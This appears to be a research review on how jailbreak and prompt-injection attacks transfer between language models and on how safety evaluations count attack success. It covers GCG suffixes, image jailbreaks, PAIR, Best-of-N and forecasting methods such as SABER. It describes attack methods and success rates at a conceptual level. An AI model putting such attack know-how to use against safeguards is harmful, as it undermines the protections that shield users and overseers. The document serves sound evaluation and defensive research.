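| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The researchers chose the 20 combinations of task and attack behind these figures because the strings had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time. The transfer rates are therefore higher than an attacker would get from unselected attempts, yet they still drop sharply outside the Qwen family. Some of the success within the family may come from the plain instruction, which the injection also contains, rather than from the strings. On Qwen3-4B, that instruction alone worked about 20% to 25% of the time in two of the four kinds of environment tested, and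 almost never in the other two.

The two columns are also evidence against a simple link between strength and transfer. The strings made for one task were more successful on the source model, but those made for many tasks did better on every target model for which the study gives separate figures. Requiring the strings to work across many tasks seems to have kept the search from relying on details specific to one task.

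GPT-5 was still vulnerable despite the poor transfer. When Hofer and colleagues had one copy of GPT-5 write and revise injections while testing them on another, only about 5% worked. But a test that relied on the transferred strings would have missed most of this vulnerability.

### Image jailbreaks

The gap between success on the source model and transfer to other models is widest for vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. In a common design, a vision network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a connecting network converts these into a form the language model can use. An attacker with full access can adjust the pixels until the model answers harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

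*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer, using more than 40 models. The images always jailbroke the model they were optimised against, within about 500 steps. But an image made on one model did not jailbreak the others, even those with the same vision network or the same language model.

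Optimising an image on several models at once often helps it transfer between image classifiers, so the researchers tried this with groups of eight models. Each image broke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Optimising for much longer didn't help. These attacks were strong by the standards of the classifier experiments, and many worked on several models, but they had no useful margin on a model outside the group.

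The images transferred only between near copies of a model. When the target differed from the source only in having been trained on extra data, the image raised a score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. When the target was the source after two more passes through its training data, the score was about 40%, not much above the 30% without an attack. Images optimised on eight near copies at once worked almost as well on a ninth, unless the ninth had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

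Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to claim that transferable image jailbreaks don't exist, and later work found some. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) presented an attack called UltraBreak, which optimises a single image on one source model, Qwen2-VL, for use with many requests. The table compares it with an older attack, UMK, on two sets of harmful requests. The figures for other models are averages over five open models.

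| Attack | Source, SafeBench | Other models, SafeBench | Source, AdvBench | Other models, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 41% | 0.4% | 6% |
| UMK | 98% | 20% | 70% | 5% |
| UltraBreak | 82% | 71% | 73% | 52% |

For the SafeBench requests, UMK was the most successful attack on the source model, but on the other models it did worse than sending the requests with no attack. UltraBreak was less successful on the source model but transferred far better.

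UltraBreak's transfer rates should be compared with how often the models answered harmful requests without an attack. On SafeBench, the other models already answered 41% of the requests, and the attack added 30 percentage points. On three commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average rose from 20% to 32%, on a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones. The attack also rewords the request, in addition to adding an image. On AdvBench, the rewording alone succeeded about 25% of the time on average across four of the open models, and adding the image raised this to 58%. On one of the four, LLaVA, the rewording alone reached 91%, and the image added less than two points.

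The image still made a large difference on the other three, so the earlier failures don't show that vision-language models are safe from transferred images. As with defensive distillation, the models seemed protected partly because earlier attacks searched in the wrong way. But UltraBreak's targets were mostly small open models, and its results on the commercial models were modest.

### Attacks on input and attacks on internals

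Attacks made from text or photographs of handwritten digits can transfer between models, but images optimised to attack vision-language models often don't. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this depends on where the attack acts. Models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but they may represent those inputs differently internally. An attack on the input can exploit what the models have in common, while an attack on the internal representation depends on how one particular model stores information.

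Suppose, for example, that one network turns an input into the pair $(u, v)$ and outputs the first number, while another turns it into $(v, u)$ and outputs the second. Both networks output $u$ for every input, so any change to the input affects their outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues prove a more general version. Let a network compute $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input and $w$ the weights that turn this into an output. A second network computes the same function but stores a rotated version of the representation. If an attacker finds the change to the representation that does most damage to the first network and applies it to the second, the ratio of the damage is

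$$\frac{\text{damage to the target}}{\text{damage to the source}} = \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle by which the rotation turns $w$. The same cosine governed transfer between classifiers, but there it described the angle between gradients with respect to the input. For a random rotation, the cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, where $H$ is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, that is about 1.2%. An attacker would have to make the change some 80 times larger to do the same damage, and half the time it would push the target the wrong way.

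To test this on language models, the researchers fed optimised lists of numbers, called "soft prompts", directly into a model in place of words. These could break the model they were optimised on, though their success varied greatly from run to run, and they had almost no effect on separately developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed in the amount or kind of further training. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for those versions and below 0.05 for separately developed models.

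On this account, an image shown to a vision-language model acts like a change to internal representations, because each model's connecting network converts images in its own way. Text suffixes, which all the models read as input, transferred better. Suffixes optimised on two vision-language models had success rates of up to 100% on some of 14 other models, although a single suffix could also score 0% on some of them.

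That spread, and the sharp drop in the success of GCG strings outside the Qwen family, show that acting on the input isn't enough for an attack to transfer. The proof assumes that source and target compute exactly the same function, in which case text attacks must transfer perfectly. Commercial models differ in what they refuse, which is the behaviour a jailbreak tries to change. UltraBreak also shows that image attacks can transfer between models. Cui and colleagues found shapes resembling letters in their optimised images and argue that models trained to read text in pictures respond to these shapes in similar ways. If so, whether an attack uses features that many models share may matter more than whether it uses text or images.

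Gupta and colleagues' work with image classifiers also weakens the original rule. They trained ten networks of the same design and allowed increasingly large changes to the images or to the representations. Larger changes made the attack stronger on the source network but didn't improve transfer. Carlini and Wagner and others had improved transfer by raising κ, but the experiments aren't directly comparable because Gupta and colleagues' attacks had to work on 20 images at once and produce one chosen wrong answer.

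### Objectives that demand too much

GCG's objective may itself steer the search towards attacks that work on only one model. It rewards a fixed opening sentence, even if the model would comply in other words. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two unnecessary demands: the reply must follow a pattern the prompt doesn't specify, and every later token must match, down to details such as line breaks and bold type, which models use differently. A prompt that meets these demands on one model may be fitted to how that model words and formats its replies rather than to anything that weakens refusals in general.

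The researchers removed the demands separately and together, using Llama 3 8B as the source model and five open models and two older GPT models as targets. Each result in the table is the average of three runs.

| Demands kept in the formula | Success on the source | Average success on the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| Reply pattern only | 25.8% | 14.1% |
| Matching later tokens only | 51.0% | 44.8% |
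| Neither | 85.2% | 50.3% |

Most of the gain in transfer came from dropping the demand for a set pattern. After that, dropping the other demand raised success on the source model by 34 points but transfer by less than 6. So the same improvement on the source model can increase transfer a lot or very little, depending on how the attacker achieves it.

The gains were also largest on easy targets. Success on Vicuna, an early open model with weak safeguards, rose from 18% to 88%, while on GPT-4 it rose from 6% to 13.5%. With Llama 2 as the source model, success on Llama 3 rose only from 2.5% to 5.2%.

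UltraBreak is consistent with this even though it adds constraints, because they apply to the input. The image must still work when shifted, rotated or resized, and it must be fairly smooth. UltraBreak also loosens the demand on the output by rewarding replies with roughly the right meaning instead of exact words. On SafeBench, removing the image constraints raised success on the source model from 82% to 90% but cut average success on four other models from 72% to 52%. On AdvBench, removing them lowered both, so better transfer doesn't always reduce success on the source.

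### Moving away from refusal

Ball and colleagues searched language models' internal representations for signs that a suffix would transfer. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in these representations. It is the model's average representation of harmful prompts minus its average representation of harmless ones. Adding this direction to a harmless prompt's representation makes the model refuse, and removing it from a harmful prompt's representation makes refusal less likely.

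Three measures based on this direction were strongly correlated with transfer, both between requests and between models:

- how far the request alone lies along the refusal direction;
- how far the suffix pushes the representation back along it;
- how far the suffix moves the representation at right angles to it.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers and the refusal direction is the first axis. A harmful request alone is at $(3, 1)$, and adding a suffix moves it to $(1, 4)$. The suffix pushes the representation 2 units away from refusal and 3 units sideways.

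The push measures how far a suffix moves the model's representation away from refusal, so it is the closest thing here to a classifier's margin. The three most successful suffixes for each model had a large push, while the three least successful barely moved the representation. This gives some support to the idea that stronger attacks transfer better. How strongly a model refuses the request without the suffix also matters, which fits the suspicion that some of the transfer in Angell and colleagues' test came from requests that many models refuse only weakly.

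The sideways movement fits the classifier picture less well. In the linear model, only movement towards the target's boundary helps an attack transfer, but here movement at right angles to that direction was associated with more transfer. Refusal may depend on more than one direction, or a large sideways shift may disrupt how the model understands the request. The correlations aren't enough to tell which. Ball and colleagues also used their findings to raise the success rates of existing attacks, which suggests that at least some of the properties they measured help attacks succeed.

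### What survives of the classifier rule

For classifiers, the cleanest evidence came from raising κ while keeping the source, attack method and target the same. The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks would be to build attacks with one method on one source, stop at several levels of strength, and try them all on the same targets. None of these studies did that. Schaeffer and colleagues came closest when they kept optimising their images, and they saw no gain in transfer.

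Scores on a source model can help an attacker choose attacks, but not build them. If the attacker has a varied collection of prompts and the source resembles the target, the prompts with the highest average scores on the source are the best ones to try first. If the source is very different from the target, a high score may reflect only the source's peculiarities. When the attacks come from several sources, one that barely succeeds against a model that rarely fails can be more likely to transfer than one that reliably succeeds against a model that often fails.

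Evaluators can overestimate a robust model's safety if they test it only with attacks borrowed from weaker models. The attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL all failed on Claude Opus 4.5, so a test using only those attacks would have given it a perfect score. But people who attacked Opus 4.5 directly broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

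## When do safety evaluations stop attacking?

Published success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 run from 0.5% to 63%. The lower figure is the share of attempts that succeeded in the public prompt-injection competition. The higher figure comes from a benchmark test by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition. In that test, very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's news report *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attacks and scenarios differed, but much of the spread comes from how many attempts the testers made and what they counted.

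Some evaluations stop attacking a request as soon as one attempt succeeds. More evaluations count a request as broken after one success, whether or not they keep attacking it.

### Counting a request as broken

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual attack success rate in a form that allows for early stopping. With $R$ harmful requests and a budget of at most $N$ attempts on each, it is

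$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\big[\, J(q_i, y_{i,t}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le N_i \,\big], \qquad N_i \le N .$$

Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{i,t}$ is the model's reply on attempt $t$, and $J$ equals 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success. The bracket equals 1 if any attempt on the request succeeded and 0 otherwise. $N_i$ is the number of attempts the evaluator made, which is smaller than $N$ if the attempts ended early.

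Stopping at the first success can't change the attack success rate (ASR), because the request already counts as broken. If the evaluator records which attempt succeeded first, the same run also gives the rate for every smaller number of attempts. ASR@3, for example, is the share of requests whose first success came by the third attempt. Continuing after a success would reveal other things, such as how often repeated attempts succeed on the same request.

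| Request | Outcome of five attempts | Record if the evaluator stops at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | Broken on attempt 1 |
| B | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✗ | Broken on attempt 3 |
| C | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✓ | Broken on attempt 5 |
| D | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | Not broken |

ASR@1 is 25%, ASR@3 is 50% and ASR@5 is 75% with or without early stopping, but only the full record shows that the model complied with request A every time and with request B once.

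The full record also gives the share of attempts that succeed, here 7 of 20, or 35%. An evaluator who stops early makes 14 attempts and sees 3 successes, or 21%. That figure is too low because early stopping gives too much weight to hard requests. Request D uses all five attempts, while request A drops out after one.

### Four stopping rules

| Stopping rule | When the attempts end | What the result can show |
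|---|---|---|
| One attempt per request | After one reply | How many requests break at the first try |
| First success within a budget | At the first success, or when the budget runs out | ASR at every budget up to the limit |
| Fixed number of attempts | When the budget runs out, whatever happens | ASR at every budget, and how often each request breaks |
| Search for a universal jailbreak | When one attack works on enough different requests, or the testers give up | Whether the testers found such an attack, and how long it took |

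Angell and colleagues made a fixed number of attempts per prompt, and Kapoor and colleagues made a fixed number per request. Fixing the number doesn't help if the evaluator discards every result after the first success.

The rules also don't define an attempt, which could be a single reply, a whole conversation, or the result of a long computer search.

### Automated attacks in research

With its default settings, GCG, the token-by-token suffix search, requires 256,000 forward passes through the model to score possible next tokens and 500 backward passes to compute gradients, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). The target then writes one reply for a judge to score, so the whole search counts as one attempt per request when attempts are measured in judged replies. If the final suffix fails, the request counts as safe, even if an earlier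 suffix would have worked.

Evaluators can instead judge a reply after every step of the search and count any success. Beyer and colleagues call the result many-trial ASR, and they say that safety evaluations often confuse it with single-trial ASR. The difference can be large, as Liao and Sun found when they tried every suffix from a GCG search. Even two many-trial results may not be comparable. On one Llama 3.1 model, Beyer and colleagues got rates from 71% to 85% by changing only details such as the numerical precision of the weights and the filter for unusual characters.

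PAIR, by contrast, stops at the first success. One language model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the first model revises the prompt. Beyer and colleagues put the limit at 60 replies per request.

Safety evaluations stop an attack once it succeeds because this saves compute. At 500 tokens per reply, 60 rounds take 60,000 forward passes for the attacking model and the target together, not counting the judge's. Stopping after a success in the fifth round reduces the total to 5,000.

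With early stopping, the judge's verdict determines when the search ends. If the judge wrongly accepts a vague reply in the second round, the attack stops, even if a later round would have produced real help. Nguyen and colleagues warn that stopping on a judge's verdict changes which replies exist to be scored. A stricter judge used afterwards can reject the vague reply, but it can't score replies from rounds that were never run.

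Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models, using 50 requests. They adapted the attacks to their computing resources, so PAIR, for instance, ran three parallel searches of up to three rounds each. The budgets for six of the attacks are below.

| Attack | Replies generated per request | Replies considered at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction framing (DeepInception) | 1 | 1 |
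| GCG | 1 | 1 |
| Translation into rarely used languages | 4 | 4 |
| Persuasive rewording | 5 | 5 |
| PAIR | up to 9 | 3 |
| Repeated rewriting | up to 25 | 5 |

A table of success rates for these attacks would compare some that get one attempt with others that get as many as 25, and Nguyen and colleagues say that their own results don't put the attacks on equal terms. To see how much this mattered, they gave two attacks on Vicuna the same number of replies. When rewriting had 25 replies and DeepInception had one, a language-model judge scored rewriting as successful on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. When both had five, rewriting's success rate was 50 percentage points lower than DeepInception's.

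That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of replies, because rewriting also went from five separate searches to one. But a lead of 32 points became a deficit of 50 with the same model and requests. A reader who saw only the first comparison would have picked the wrong attack for a test with five tries.

Shared benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardise how researchers run attacks, partly to stop the budgets behind published attack success rates from varying. Beyer and colleagues report that many new attacks still come with their own separate code, so these budgets continue to vary.

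Making more attempts per request doesn't make up for testing few requests. Beyer and colleagues found published evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. If an attack breaks 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%, even if the model always gives the same reply to a given request. An evaluator with limited computing power therefore has to choose between learning more about each request and covering more requests. Stopping at the first success frees some of that computing power to cover more requests.

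### Anthropic's results by number of attempts

Anthropic has published results at several attempt counts for prompt injections, rather than jailbreaks, against its models acting as agents. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the tests include campaigns of 200 attempts by an automated attacker that adjusts its approach after each failure. Each attempt is a new version of the attack, so success rises with more attempts both because the attacker learns and because it gets more tries.

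The table combines figures that VentureBeat and The Decoder took from Gray Swan's tests and from Anthropic's system cards, which are the safety reports that accompany new models. The results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a second Decoder article, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
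| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% |

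A one-attempt test of Opus 4.6 operating a computer would have missed most of its vulnerability. But in the coding test, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so allowing more attempts doesn't always reveal more. The two Gray Swan tests may use different attacks and scenarios, so the drop from 33.6% at ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% at fifteen for Opus 5 isn't reliable evidence of progress. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable because the test and the number of attempts were the same.

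These curves come from careful testing over many attempts, but they record only whether the attacker succeeded at least once. They would look the same whether the testers stopped at the first success or continued to the 200th attempt. They also can't show whether an attack that succeeded on the 40th attempt would succeed again.

A success rate can be misread even when the number of attempts is stated. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports from the card for Claude Fable 5 that attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat describes the 2.09% as the rate for single attempts with safeguards on, down from 7.03% without them. If the two figures are comparable, 0.41% is an average over attempts rather than the chance of a break within 200 attempts, and the share of scenarios that broke at least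 once could be much higher.

A result of zero successful attacks is easier to interpret, because early stopping never takes effect and the attacker uses the whole budget under either rule. The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios for Opus 5 as a browser agent. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. A zero is more reassuring when it rests on more attempts and better ones.

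### Three ways of counting at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, uses a different count in each of three tests.

The first is a fixed set of difficult jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, scored by the share the model refuses. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to get past GPT models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The test is closest to one attempt per request, although its description doesn't include the number of replies per prompt. The prompts don't adapt to Astra, so the test covers transferred attacks but not an attacker who works on Astra directly.

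OpenAI covers that case with a second test, in which automated attackers hold conversations with the model and change their strategy in response to its answers. The result is a defender success rate for each budget $n$. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the $n$ attempts, so the rate is simply

$$\text{defender success at } n = 1 - \text{ASR@}n .$$

This measure is strict and becomes stricter as the budget grows. As with Anthropic's curves, the result is the same whether or not the attacker continues after succeeding.

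For indirect prompt injection, OpenAI instead averages the defender's success over individual queries. Astra scored 99.79%, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold reduction. The average doesn't show whether the remaining failures are spread over many scenarios or concentrated in a few where attacks succeed easily.

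The last two measures can give very different scores. In the example with four requests, the model withstood 13 of 20 attempts, so its defender success averaged over queries is 65%. It withstood all five attempts on only one request, so its worst-case score is 25%. One developer's average is therefore not comparable with another's worst case.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen conversations in its products, so they measure one layer of its defences. The report doesn't state how many attempts these figures are based on or when the attempts stopped.

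### Attacking after the first success

The public competition was the clearest case of testing that continued after a model had broken. Dziemian and colleagues let participants attack the same model in the same scenario as often as they liked. Participants saw how the agent responded to each attempt, then decided whether to submit it for judging. The organisers removed exact duplicates, leaving 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes.

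Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues base their published rates on attempts, so any attempt a participant chose not to submit counts as a failure. That seems reasonable for measuring an attacker's effort, since participants had little reason to hold back an attack they could see had worked.

The organisers kept each scenario open after a model's first break, which gave them thousands of attacks to analyse and rerun. Stopping at the first break would have given them at most 533 successes, one for each of 13 models in 41 scenarios. They could also see that successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. A test that ended at the first break couldn't have shown whether further breaks were equally easy to find.

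A weakness of open-ended testing is that nobody controls how the attempts are distributed. Participants chose their scenarios and could switch models, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The organisers limited the problem by hiding the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of people, between 130 and 160. Still, a model's rate depends partly on which scenarios people spent their time on. A fixed number of attempts per scenario would avoid this, but would also cut off the most persistent attackers.

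### Searching for a universal jailbreak

Some developers look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that unlocks many kinds of harmful help. One harmful reply matters less to them, so their testers keep attacking after narrower attacks succeed. OpenAI took this approach in automated red-teaming for GPT-5.6, and improved the model's safeguards to cover the universal jailbreaks it found.

Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" when testing the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Opus 5.5. This result concerns severity rather than breadth, but it also doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. Anthropic still chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks for the model, which causes more false alarms. How informative a failed search is depends on the skill and time that went into it, so the hours spent matter as much here as the number of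 attempts does elsewhere.

The result also depends on how many requests an attack must work on to count as universal. Dziemian and colleagues use the word for attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios. Those strategies would not have qualified if the rule had required all 41.

A strict rule can also miss an attacker who combines narrow attacks. Suppose a test has five requests. One attack gets the model to answer the first two, another works on the next two, and a third works on the last. The attacker gets all five answers, yet the testers correctly report that they found no universal jailbreak. A bug bounty that paid only for universal jailbreaks would give people little reason to report any of the three attacks.

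### Sending a successful attack again

Continuing to attack is different from repeating an attack that worked. In the competition, participants gained nothing by sending a winning text to the same model again in the same scenario, because the organisers removed duplicates. When the organisers later reran attacks, they included the original models but sent each attack only once. They used at most nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, which kept the easiest scenarios from dominating the sample.

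Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure its safeguards still covered them. Software developers call this regression testing. It can catch a fixed weakness that has returned, but it doesn't measure how reliably the original attack worked.

The number of repeats matters even for this narrower purpose. A jailbreak that still works one time in ten would fail a single retest 90% of the time and appear fixed. *Path to Astra* doesn't state how many times OpenAI resends each jailbreak.

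## What does one success say about repeated attempts?

Suppose an evaluator sends a model many rewordings of one harmful request, and the fortieth gets a harmful reply. The evaluator may want to know the success rate of fresh attempts, $p$, which is how often further rewordings would work. Or they may want to know the reuse probability of the fortieth rewording, which is how often it would work if someone sent it again. The two can differ widely, and a record that the request "broke" isn't enough to determine either one.

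### Fresh attempts on one request

If each fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1 - p$, and $N$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1 - p)^N$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^N .$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with a probability $p$ of 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. A request that succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts may therefore have a $p$ of 1% or of 50%.

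The formula works only if the attempts differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) names two possible sources of difference: randomness in how the attack rewrites the request, and randomness in the target or its defence. If neither is present, sending a prompt 100 times amounts to one attempt. The formula also doesn't fit attacks such as PAIR that learn from each failure, because their $p$ changes from one attempt to the next.

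Judging errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, 100 refusals will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests many times, a search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, while a stricter judge gave 50%.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

An evaluation covers many requests, and some are harder to break than others. If request $i$ has success rate $p_i$ and there are $R$ requests, the expected attack success rate is

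$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i=1}^{R} (1 - p_i)^N .$$

Putting the average $p$ into the formula for a single request overestimates ASR over repeated attempts. Suppose two requests have success rates of 19% and 1%, which average 10%. If both had a rate of 10%, ASR@100 would be 99.997%. But the easy request is almost certain to break within 100 attempts, while the hard one has a 63% chance, so the actual ASR@100 is 82%. The easy requests break in the first few attempts, which leaves only the harder ones for later attempts.

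*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how an attack's success rate changes over thousands of attempts. The attack repeatedly sent a request with random changes to its spelling and capitalisation until a reply counted as harmful or it had made 10,000 attempts. On 159 requests from HarmBench, the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. Sending each request once, unchanged, worked on 0.6% of requests.

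For most of the models tested, the results roughly followed a power law, in which multiplying $N$ by ten multiplies $-\log(\text{ASR})$ by the same factor each time. Once most requests have broken, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is close to the share still unbroken. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000. For text attacks, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that broke most often.

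For a single request, the formula gives an exponential fall in the chance of surviving, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for each request on the same data and traced the power law to the mix of requests. After $N$ attempts, almost all requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ have broken and almost all with $p$ well below $1/N$ have not, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$. How fast it falls therefore depends on how many very hard requests there are.

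Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. This also explains why one model, Llama 3 8B, broke faster than any power law predicts. It was the model on which every request could be broken within the budget, so it had no tail of very hard requests. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern arises partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty. If so, another set of requests could give a different exponent, or no power law at all.

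### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that the success rates of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set its shape:

$$\text{density at } p \;\propto\; p^{\alpha - 1} (1 - p)^{\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{average } p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta} .$$

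A small $\alpha$ puts many requests close to zero. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives an exact result:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j} .$$

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt on a request fails after $j$ attempts have failed. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the first attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time. On requests where it fails, the second succeeds 7.4% of the time. On requests where the first 100 attempts fail, the next succeeds only 0.4% of the time.

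For large $N$, the product simplifies to a power law:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha + \beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} N^{-\alpha} ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For these values the formula is $1 - 1.69 \, N^{-0.4}$, so ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share to 40% of what it was. The table compares the exact result with a set of requests that all have the same average success rate.

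| Attempts per request | All requests at 9.1% | Beta distribution, α = 0.4, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.8% |

To make a forecast, the evaluator makes $n$ attempts on every request and counts the successes. A computer then finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The version of SABER that usually did best starts from the measured rate at $n$ and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

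$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n) \left( \frac{n}{N} \right)^{\alpha} .$$

In the example, a measured rate of 73.6% at 100 attempts gives a forecast of 89.5% at 1,000 attempts ($1 - 0.264 \times 0.1^{0.4}$).

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler baseline, which puts each request's observed success rate into $1 - (1 - p)^N$, had an average error of 12.04 points. The table gives the results against GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges.

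| Attack | Measured ASR@1000 | Baseline forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to write suffixes (ADV-LLM) | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random text changes, as in Best-of-N | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Model trained to write jailbreaks (Jailbreak-R1) | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The baseline does badly because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with a $p$ of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99.3% chance of at least one in 1,000. SABER uses the other requests to estimate how many requests like this there are. Its estimates were still below the measured rate in nine of the twelve combinations, by up to six points, so its errors mostly made the models look safer than they were.

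The first two attacks in the table also show that a ranking can depend on the number of attempts allowed. With one attempt per request, ADV-LLM beat the random text changes. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 they led by 17 points. An evaluator who compared the attacks by ASR@1 would have rated the random changes as weaker, even though they are more dangerous when an attacker makes many attempts.

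In simulations with 159 requests, making 50 attempts on each gave estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ almost as good as making 1,000. Adding requests continued to improve the estimates, so once each request has had a few dozen attempts, testing new requests is more useful than making more attempts on the same ones.

### How far can the curve be extended?

SABER's formula has ASR approaching 100% as $N$ grows because it assumes that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, in which no request has a $p$ of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues give a second version in which a share $\pi$ of requests can never break, so ASR levels off at $1 - \pi$. After 100 failures, a request that never breaks looks the same as one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts, so the choice of version matters most when predicting ASR for far more attempts than were tested.

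Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only approximate. In attacks on two Qwen models with 400 requests, the exponent kept growing with $N$ instead of staying fixed. Biroli fitted several formulas to the first 100 attempts and compared their forecasts with results for up to 10,000. SABER's Beta distribution was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other in forecasting the share of unbroken requests. Biroli's own formula, in which very hard requests are rarer, was typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

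With a finite test set, the curve also becomes exponential once only the hardest request is left, because it then depends on that request alone. Biroli suggests this explains why other researchers saw a power law turn into an exponential at high budgets.

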